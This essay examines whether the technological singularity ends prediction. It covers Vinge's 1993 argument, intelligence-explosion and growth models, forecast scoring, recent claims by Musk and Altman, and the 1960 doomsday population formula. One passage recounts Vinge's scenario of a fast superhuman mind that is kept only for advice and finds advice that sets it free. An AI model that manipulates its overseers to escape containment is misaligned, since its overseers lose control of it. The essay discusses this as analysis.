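# The technological singularity as a limit on prediction, and whether institutions can forecast advanced AI

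## What the singularity is and how institutions forecast

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) smarter than people makes technological change too fast or too strange for existing models to describe. Writers disagree on the details. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term, from acceleration to infinite progress, which hardly anyone thinks plausible. In his reading, most of the literature focuses on accelerating change, an explosion of machine intelligence, and a "prediction horizon" beyond which people cannot predict what will happen.

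The last of these, the event-horizon claim, is that people cannot predict the future after the creation of superhuman intelligence. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made it famous in a 1993 essay. It is often accompanied by a more modest claim, that established institutions such as budget offices, central banks and government laboratories lack the tools to forecast advanced AI. The two are easy to confuse, but they have very different consequences. If Vinge was right, no institution could forecast much better than the present ones do, whereas if only the modest claim is true, better tools would help.

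### Singularities and horizons

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. A simple example is 1/x. At x = 0.1 the function equals 10, at x = 0.001 it equals 1,000, and at x = 0 it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. A formula can have a singularity without anything in the world being infinite.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has singularities too, though physicists still argue over how to define them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) sets out the most widely accepted approach, in which a spacetime is singular if some path through it ends and cannot be continued. An astronaut on such a path would run out of spacetime after a finite time by her own watch. The theory predicts a singularity of this kind inside a typical black hole. Some physicists accept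 it as a real feature of the universe. Many others take it as a sign that general relativity is being applied outside the range in which it works. Newton's theory similarly gives infinite values for a mass squeezed into a point, and nobody believes those values are real.

An event horizon is the surface around a black hole beyond which light cannot escape, though light from just outside it still can. For a body with the mass of the Sun, its radius would be about three kilometres. The known laws of physics still hold at the horizon, unlike at a singularity. A person falling through would notice nothing unusual, and she could not locate the horizon by any local measurement, since its position depends partly on what falls in later. A distant observer would see her watch tick ever more slowly and would never see her cross.

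Physicists can use general relativity to calculate what happens to a traveller inside a black hole's horizon, even though she can no longer send signals out. They cannot continue the calculation past the singularity.

Popular accounts of the technological singularity blur this difference between a black hole's singularity and its horizon. In *The Singularity*, an essay for the Long Now Foundation, Brand (1999) quoted Stephen Hawking on the place where "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". Hawking was describing the singularity at the centre, but Brand then described people treating whatever lies beyond the *horizon* as unknowable. The physics of black holes does not support that step. If the horizon metaphor applies to AI at all, it suggests that people might cross the horizon without noticing.

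### From von Neumann to Good

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technological progress through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and wrote that humanity seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue in its familiar form.

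Later writers usually credit the thought to von Neumann, but the sentence is Ulam's summary of a conversation, and in it he mentions neither intelligent machines nor forecasting. Even if human affairs cannot continue in their present form, people might still be able to foresee the next one. The technical meaning of "essential singularity" would suit the stronger reading, that nobody can foresee it. Arbitrarily close to such a point, a function takes almost every possible value infinitely often, so its behaviour nearby does not show where it is heading. Ulam may have had this in mind, or he may have meant only a dramatic break.

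In the same memoir, Ulam recalls that most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were amazingly correct. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come. Ulam suspected that too much game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, had led von Neumann to expect events to be more rational than they are.

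Seven years later, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The modern term for roughly the same thing is superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best people in nearly all intellectual work. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. "Thus the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make," Good concluded, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

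The philosopher David Chalmers later reconstructed the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). In his version, a machine smarter than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design something smarter than the best that people can design. Because people designed the machine, it can design something smarter than itself, and each successor can do the same. The argument assumes that one can compare the intelligence of different systems on some common measure. It also assumes that there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's term for obstacles such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

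The argument does not establish how quickly machines would improve. Good's chain of ever-smarter machines would remain intact even if a machine needed a century to design a successor one per cent better. In current usage, an intelligence explosion is a faster process, in which AI improves AI in a feedback loop and years of progress happen in months or less. The argument needs a further assumption about growth to reach that conclusion.

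### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when its doubling time stays constant, and hyperbolic when the doubling time shrinks fast enough that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

Chalmers illustrated the second kind with an argument from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the singularity. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year, the next two take six months, and so on.

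| Doublings so far | Size (start = 1) | Time elapsed if every doubling takes two years | Time elapsed if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 4 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 16 | 8 years | 3.75 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 years | 4 years less about 34 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 years | 4 years less about 2 minutes |

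The times in the last column are sums of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on. The total never reaches four years, however many terms are added, so infinitely many doublings fit in before that date. A smooth curve through the same points has the formula 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years. At *t* = 4, the formula divides by zero. A date like this, when a formula's value becomes infinite and it no longer describes anything real, is called a finite-time singularity. A formula for world population published in 1960 had this shape and reached infinity in November 2026.

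Exponential growth has no such date. The quantity can become enormous, but it is finite on every date, and it grows by the same percentage each year. When Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, he called the transition "one crazy exponential", but an exponential is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

The last column of the table could not come true all the way to the bottom row either. Chalmers granted that physics forbids endless doubling, if only because energy is finite. But he argued that human brains are probably far from the physical limits, which leaves room for growth well beyond the human level before those limits stop it.

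### Three ways a forecast of advanced AI can fail

A model can break down outside the range of its data with little warning. Drawn as smooth curves, the two growth paths in the table never differ by more than about six per cent during the first two years, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. At year three the exponential is at 2.8 and the hyperbola at 4. At year four the exponential reaches 4 and the hyperbola is undefined. A logistic curve, which starts out almost exponentially and flattens as it nears a ceiling, might have fitted the early data too. Sandberg sensibly concluded that a model with a finite-time singularity can describe present and near-future growth accurately and still leave its domain later. The infinity is a reason to expect some change of regime, but it doesn't indicate what the new regime will be.

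A different problem arises if the thing to be forecast is smarter than the forecaster. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, attributes to Vinge the premise that one must be at least as smart as an agent to predict it. Good had raised a similar difficulty earlier. Machines would design the later machines, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Of the three problems, only this one would make the future impossible to predict in principle, because more data would not solve it.

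Good was, however, willing to guess about the *first* ultraintelligent machine. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and thought it would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his guess about the design looks very good, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks. Forecasters have evidence about the first such machine because people build it and others can study their work.

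The evidence can also arrive too late to act on. Sandberg formalised a sketch by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence starts very low and rises by the same amount every year. People are poor at telling apart degrees of intelligence well below their own, so the machines look uniformly stupid for decades and then seem to leap suddenly through the whole human range. The problem is worse if growth accelerates. An office that measured the hyperbolic path once a year would record 1.33, then 2, then 4, and the singularity would occur when the fourth measurement was due. Unlike the gap in intelligence, this is partly a measurement problem, so frequent tests that can detect progress far below the human level would give institutions some time to act.

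### Four forecasting tools

Institutions mostly forecast with four tools, often in combination. The simplest is trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and extending it. The method is easy to use, anyone can check it, and it needs no theory of why the trend exists. But without a theory, a forecaster can extrapolate a trend that doesn't determine the outcome. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay relied on hardware trends to put the singularity in 2021, and he later marked the essay obsolete. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software, in which case even a perfect forecast of chip speeds would not have been enough to date the singularity.

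Structural models replace the bare curve with equations for what causes what. In a simple one from the economics of growth, new knowledge appears at a rate proportional to existing knowledge raised to some power φ. If φ equals 1, knowledge grows exponentially. If φ is even slightly above 1, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. If φ is below 1, growth is slower, but the equation traced backwards reaches zero knowledge at a finite date in the past. Sandberg discussed economists who kept only the exponential case because they considered the other two results implausible. He objected that nobody should require such an abstract model to hold for all time. His objection seems right, and a modeller who rejects equations because they produce an explosion cannot then cite the remaining model as evidence against one. When modellers use structural models more carefully, they have to state their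 assumptions openly and can show how much the answer changes when one assumption does. Sandberg suggested that this may matter more than the predictions.

Expert judgement draws on evidence that equations leave out. An institution asks informed people what they expect, preferably as a probability, and may combine their answers. In 2010, for example, Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Outsiders find such judgements hard to check, and even brilliant people with good records can be badly wrong, as von Neumann was in his pessimism after the war.

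A scenario is a detailed description of a possible future, offered without claiming that it is the most likely one. Planners use scenarios to test whether a policy would survive events that trend lines don't include. Scenarios can mislead people because each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable, since every detail has to come true.

### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Judging such forecasts requires many of them and a scoring rule. The most common rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible.

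Suppose a forecaster answers three yes-or-no questions about next year's AI systems:

| Forecast probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | happened (1) | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | did not happen (0) | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | happened (1) | 0.81 |

The average is 0.94/3, or about 0.31. Someone who knew nothing and answered 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, which is better, because the one confident miss outweighed the two fairly good forecasts. Forecasters use the word "skill" for performance relative to a simple baseline like this. Skill matters more than the raw score because some sets of questions are much easier than others.

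The squaring also removes any reward for exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by answering 0.7. Answering 0.9 to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.25, which is worse.

Scoring a forecast requires a probability and an outcome, which forecasts of advanced AI can lack. A scenario with no probability attached has no Brier score, and neither does a remark that one "would be surprised". Chalmers's estimate of a better than even chance comes closer to being scorable, but it would need an exact number. It could not be resolved as "no" before 2100, though it could be resolved as "yes" sooner if people agreed on what counts as human-level AI.

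## Vernor Vinge's 1993 argument that prediction ends at superhuman intelligence

Vinge came to the event-horizon claim through fiction. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whom experimenters raise to human intelligence. The important sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment, but he never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told this anecdote in a later collection, recalling that he had only extrapolated a technology and had found himself "precipitated over an abyss". *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, opens with the passage.

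Vinge said he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published the idea in a short piece for the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage where he called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that a novelist who wanted to depict an intelligible world more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

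Vinge compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, where general relativity can no longer be used to predict what happens. He does not use the phrase "event horizon" in that passage or in his 1993 essay.

### The argument from speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought this intelligence might arise in a computer, in a large network together with its users, in people connected so closely to machines that the pair counted as superhuman, or in human brains improved by biologists.

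Vinge argued that animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each change has to be tested in the real world. People can simulate changes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. If people now build something that runs such simulations much faster still, he argued, the result will be as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. The faster progress would include the creation of still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale. Changes that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

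Only that last step is about prediction, and the earlier ones do not establish it. They are reasons to expect rapid change, which can still be predictable. Engineers, for example, can calculate what an explosive charge will do even though it goes off in a fraction of a second.

Vinge came closer to filling the gap later in the essay, when he distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" involves more than speed, though he admitted that it is hard to say precisely what. To illustrate the difference, he doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

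Vinge argued that even a weakly superhuman mind, one that is human-like but much faster, could not be safely locked up and used only for its advice. If it thought a million times faster than its captors, a year of its thought would take about 32 seconds of their time. Vinge had little doubt that within some years of its own time it would find advice that set it free. But given a record and enough patience, people could in principle follow such a mind's reasoning afterwards, and they would know roughly what sort of things it wants. Discarding our existing models therefore makes sense only for strong superhumanity, which the argument from speed gives no reason to expect.

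His other evidence was the experience of his fellow novelists. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology may do, and Vinge reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now they met it even in stories about interplanetary travel. This is decent evidence about novels, but it may not carry over to institutional forecasting. A budget office mostly needs totals and doesn't have to work out what a superhuman character says next, as a novelist does.

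### The dates

Vinge based his timing largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Nobody knew how far computers were from matching the brain's raw power. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, most participants thought they would match it in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, the smaller gap would close in about 20 years and the larger in about 66, around 2058. Hardware could therefore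 match the brain within Vinge's window or almost three decades after it, depending on how much a single neuron computes, which was still unsettled.

### Three schools that disagree

Vinge's essay combines faster progress, self-improving machines and an unknowable future, and many later writers have not distinguished between the three. Yudkowsky (2007) complained about the resulting "Singularity paste" and separated three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a stronger claim.

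| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future weirder than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the future after that point | Vernor Vinge |
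| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than people can go on to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | I. J. Good and Yudkowsky himself |

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099. The event-horizon school holds that no such prediction is possible. The intelligence-explosion school holds that the forecast will be far too low, because faster minds will speed up the research. Although Yudkowsky didn't spell it out, these two schools also conflict with each other, because the claim that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits is a prediction about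 the period that the event-horizon school considers unpredictable.

People who cite accelerating progress as evidence that forecasting is about to fail are therefore moving from Kurzweil's school to Vinge's without an argument. If Kurzweil's smooth curves hold, they count against Vinge's claim because they can be used to make predictions.

### Predicting a better chess player

Yudkowsky used chess to explain the strong event-horizon claim, which he was describing rather than defending. Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to the claim, you must play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move, and you would likewise have to be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do. The future after its creation is therefore "absolutely unpredictable".

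Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a page from a now-archived site on mathematics and AI, gives a short proof of the premise about chess. If a weak player could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position, that player could make the same moves and play at least as well as Deep Blue. The weak player doesn't play that well, so they can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves. The same holds for Deep Blue's programmers. When they built a program stronger than themselves, they gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves without a machine's help.

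The conclusion does not follow, because an outcome can be predictable even when the moves leading to it are not. A weak chess player facing Deep Blue can justifiably be more than 99 per cent sure of losing without being able to predict its next move. If every turn offers 20 legal moves and they all seem equally likely to the player, the chance of guessing the next one is 5 per cent, and the chance of guessing forty in a row is about 1 in 10⁵².

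The article *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using exactly the probabilities that the observer would have given to Deep Blue's moves. The observer therefore expects the same from both programs on any single turn, but expects to lose the whole game to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A strange move by Deep Blue is probably better than anything the observer could see, while a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer can predict the same moves but different results because no observer has the computing power to trace every possible line to the end of the game. The observer instead predicts the result from knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it.

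Yudkowsky's later work on AI safety studied this state of mind under the name Vingean uncertainty. As a program becomes more capable, an observer grows less confident about its actions and more confident about their result. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three in its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, so the result of any single game was hard to predict. A forecaster could have been confident that it would beat a beginner. The wider gap in ability would have made the outcome easier to predict, which is nearly the opposite of what Vinge feared.

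Chess is a favorable example for this reply because the list of legal moves is complete. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, noted that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. An AI that acts in the world has no such list of moves, and its best option may be one that nobody has thought of. People already know how to play a game like tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no superintelligence could outplay them, but most of what governments want to forecast is far less well understood.

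### When nobody knows the goal

The forecast that Deep Blue will win also depends on knowing that its programmers designed it to win. An observer who did not know its goal could predict only that it would steer the game towards a position it rates highly, which might be a win, a quick loss or a particular arrangement of pawns.

The LessWrong article gives a partial answer. In its example, people find a giant alien machine and don't know what it is for. They see metal pipes and guess that the builders chose a hard material so the pipes would keep their shape. They see superconducting cables and guess that the machine moves electricity efficiently. Even without knowing what the electricity is for, they could conclude that something very intelligent had designed the machine. The example relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will often want the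 same means, such as energy, which is useful for nearly everything.

This is real but limited knowledge. The people in the example are also studying a machine that already exists, which is easier than forecasting one. An official who wants to know about wages or tax revenue in 2045 learns little from the prediction that a superintelligence will gather energy, because that prediction would be true both in a world of general prosperity and in a world without people.

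In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a way to learn a superintelligence's goals in advance. He argued that people will build the first superintelligences, or perhaps become them, and so could shape their values. Each plausible set of values would lead to its own end state, so a forecaster who knew what the most likely builders cared about could narrow the distant future to a fairly short list of outcomes. Bostrom granted that it might be very hard to work out what world would best serve a given value, and that a serious mistake could leave a superintelligence with values nobody intended. The second problem is more damaging, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI has the goals its makers intended.

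The strong claim therefore does not hold in every case, but a narrower version does. If a mind far above the human level appears, and people know neither its goals nor its options, they will be able to forecast that it will succeed and some of the means it will use, but very little else.

### What Vinge himself predicted

Vinge still made predictions about the future. He expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite, until the old predictions of technological unemployment finally came true. He also expected new ideas to spread ever faster. When he began writing, a radical idea took decades to become commonplace, and by 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months. He thought people vastly underestimated the Internet. He predicted that the final step to superhuman intelligence would probably surprise even the researchers who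 took it.

Vinge also argued that no government could stop the process. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He described what forecasters would see if he was wrong. Hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because people had failed to automate the growing complexity of chip design. Some machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up", and the period would look like a golden age and also be the end of progress.

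Almost all of these forecasts concern the years before superhuman intelligence, so they are consistent with the event-horizon claim. Their record is mixed. Vinge was right about the Internet, but his prediction of mass unemployment is still unresolved. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, from the summer of 2026, Marcus pointed to employers that were hiring again after earlier cuts.

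But Vinge also made guesses about the world after the singularity. He thought that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and that pieces of a self might be copied and merged. He thought humans might go extinct. Human-equivalent programs might survive as components of larger minds, some of them doing only signal processing. He wrote of "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world" and recommended thinking about strong superhumanity to arrive at them, which implies that he didn't consider that world absolutely unpredictable.

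Vinge's wording changed over the years. The strongest version comes from a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, in which he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In notes for a later conference talk, Vinge (2005) wrote only that what comes beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He added that nothing had to become infinite, and that the singularity was not at all a sure thing.

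The 2005 version is much easier to defend, and it leaves room for forecasting. In the same talk, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. He compared the warning signs of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it might be beyond any rational planning. A hard takeoff would be a terrible problem for an institution because it would lack time and warning, even if it could understand the machines perfectly.

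### The replies of 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay from scientists, philosophers and novelists, and added his own. Vinge had compared people facing posthumans to goldfish facing people. Hanson thought this comparison relied on the mistaken idea that all minds can be ranked on a single scale and that none can understand those far above it. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People have general language and a developed science of minds, which let them understand a great deal about minds more capable than their own. Groups can also understand things that no single member does. Hanson expected prediction to get gradually harder the further ahead people look, as it always has, rather than to become impossible beyond a certain point, as Vinge had argued.

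This is a good answer to the claim that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible, but a weaker one to the claim that they would be unpredictable. People understand one another's general nature quite well and are still regularly surprised by what others do.

Hanson also doubted the speed of the transition. He argued that designers make the easy improvements first, so further improvements get harder as the designers get smarter. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for most of a century without accelerating. Whether improvements get harder in this way is now the central question in mathematical models of the feedback loop.

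The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" means, since a forecast doesn't have to be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. An event is completely unpredictable only if the evidence gives no reason to favour one outcome over another. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to call everything after superhuman AI unpredictable in this sense, since physics and computer science already exclude a good deal. It is very unlikely that any intelligence can send a signal faster than light. Quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Some computing problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. Bostrom made a positive physical prediction, that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the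 speed of light.

Nielsen was much less confident about social, political and economic institutions. He wasn't sure anyone could say much about how they would develop, and he noted that forecasters struggle with them even in present society. This concession is important because budget offices and central banks need exactly those forecasts, and knowing physical limits like the speed of light doesn't help produce them.

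Max More, a philosopher, gave a reason to think that even these might remain predictable for a while. A superintelligence would have to wait for experimental results, and it would need money, machinery and the cooperation of people and firms that move at their own pace. More therefore expected progress to surge without a sudden break, and remarked that computer scientists find it easier than economists to imagine a world transformed overnight. His argument is strongest for a single superintelligence that depends on people, and becomes weaker once machines also run the laboratories and factories.

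Bostrom also noticed that if the strong claim is true, and nobody can foresee anything about the world after superhuman intelligence, then nobody has a reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another. The claim could still be true, but few people act as if it were, and Vinge didn't. He compared the singularity to an avalanche that people would set off themselves, and worried about finding the right nudge.

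### The phrase since 2025

On 23 February 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." He meant the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'*. In January 2026 he said that people had entered the singularity. LaPresse (2026) reported that he described it as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon".

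Altman went further in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, writing "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" without defining either term. Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman did describe something like this in the essay, writing that AI tools were helping researchers build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" but granted that no system was yet updating its own code autonomously.

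Musk used the horizon as a point of no return, whereas Vinge's claim was about not being able to see ahead.

Altman's essay contains many forecasts. He wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. He predicted that by 2030 one person would be able to get strikingly more done than in 2020. In the 2030s, he wrote, intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant, and people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. In Yudkowsky's terms, Altman was making the accelerating-change school's argument in the event-horizon school's language. He came nearest to Vinge when he wrote that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035.

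Altman's forecast for 2026 has held up well. In September, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But Altman gave no probability and no test for a "novel insight", so sceptics can still dispute whether the result counts as one. One of them, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, argued in October in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that solving famous problems does not show that AI can invent new concepts and theories.

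Klainerman traced the talk of event horizons from Vinge's 1983 article through Musk to Altman. He took the phrase to mean a point of no return, specifically the creation of a system that can keep improving itself without people. He denied that AI had reached that point, because systems that rewrite their own software, or improve the algorithms used to train them, still work towards objectives that people set, in frameworks that people designed. Other evidence suggests that AI is getting closer. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reported in November 2026 that the evaluation group METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic. This dispute is about how autonomous AI is, and resolving it would not settle whether the future can be predicted.

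Gary Marcus considered the older meaning, a moment when people can no longer see into the future, among several possible definitions, and he didn't think it had arrived. Bostrom returned to the black hole comparison in comments quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* in August 2026. He said that for someone who crosses the event horizon, "everything still seems the same as before". On this reading, Altman's announcement is almost impossible to check.

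Altman's statements don't strictly contradict Vinge. Vinge thought prediction would end when superhuman intelligence was created, and Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was "close to building" it, so he placed the event horizon before that point. His forecasts for 2026 and 2027 would then fall in a period that Vinge also thought he could describe. His forecasts for the 2030s are harder to reconcile with Vinge, because Altman expected superintelligence to exist by then.

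In July 2026, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, observed that technology leaders now seem to use the word differently from the people who coined it. He also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who doubted that Altman believed the threshold had been met. As evidence, Russell cited Altman's forecast from a month earlier that AI could be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

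## The 1960 population formula that reached infinity in November 2026

Vinge expected prediction to fail once a mind smarter than the forecaster appeared. A growth formula can also fail on a definite date without such a mind. In a well-documented case, *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) gave a formula for world population that becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed. The United Nations projected a population of 8.3 billion for July 2026 (StatisticsTimes, *World population*, 2026).

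Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, published the formula with his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. He was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Their paper was partly a joke, but for about three decades the formula was more accurate than professional demographers' projections.

### From cooperation to infinity

Biologists of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each extra fly leaves less for the rest, and the population levels off along a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions. In the limit, the whole species would act like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better at feeding itself and surviving hazards, so each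 person's contribution to growth (births minus deaths) would rise as the population grew.

In the simplest version of this idea, each person contributes *aN* to growth, where *N* is the population and *a* is a constant. There are *N* people, so the population grows at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*²

The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/*N* instead of *N*. By the chain rule, 1/*N* changes at a rate of −(1/*N*²) × d*N*/d*t*, which is simply −*a*. So 1/*N* falls by the same amount every year, and anything that does so reaches zero on a definite date. If that date is *t*\*, then 1/*N* = *a*(*t*\* − *t*), and therefore

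*N* = *C*/(*t*\* − *t*), where *C* = 1/*a*

Suppose *C* is 180 billion, which is close to the value for real populations. Then 180 years remain when there are one billion people, 90 when there are two billion, and 45 when there are four billion. Each doubling of the population halves the remaining time.

Any power of *N* above 1, not just the square, makes the population reach infinity at a finite date, as in the growth equation with the power φ. Von Foerster and colleagues used the data to determine which power above 1 fit best, so their equation guaranteed a doomsday before they had looked at any estimates. The data could only determine its date, although growth towards a doomsday many thousands of years away would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth.

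### Fitting two thousand years

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to be copies of others. The curve that best fitted them was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The exponent was so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola above. The estimates typically differed from it by about 7 per cent, and the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way.

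Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were impressed by how stable the date seemed. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years using the evidence available in his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They added that they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their own last observation.

That last figure is correct in calendar years but very misleading. On the formula's curve, population doubles fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, then infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years. Measured in doublings, nearly all the growth the formula had to predict came after 1958.

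### What was a joke

The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) noted. The fraction 0.87 of a year does end in mid-November, but a margin of eleven years is too wide to identify a day. The paper's best-known line, that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death", was also written for effect, and in an early draft they were going to choke instead.

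That detail comes from von Foerster's archive, which the historian Alan MacEachern examined. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and according to MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, he never admitted in print that he was playing a part. He once wrote a withering rebuttal to a letter that *Science* planned to publish, then hurriedly revised it when he learned that the letter was a joke. But within weeks of the formula's publication, Time (1960) reported that he did not really believe the human race would breed itself to infinity.

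The paper's claim was conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for the previous two thousand years, as its subtitle states. Read that way, the formula was a projection, and the failure of the condition does not refute it. But von Foerster and colleagues also wrote, without the condition, that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". Many later readers dropped the condition too. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts that textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation for decades, usually at face value.

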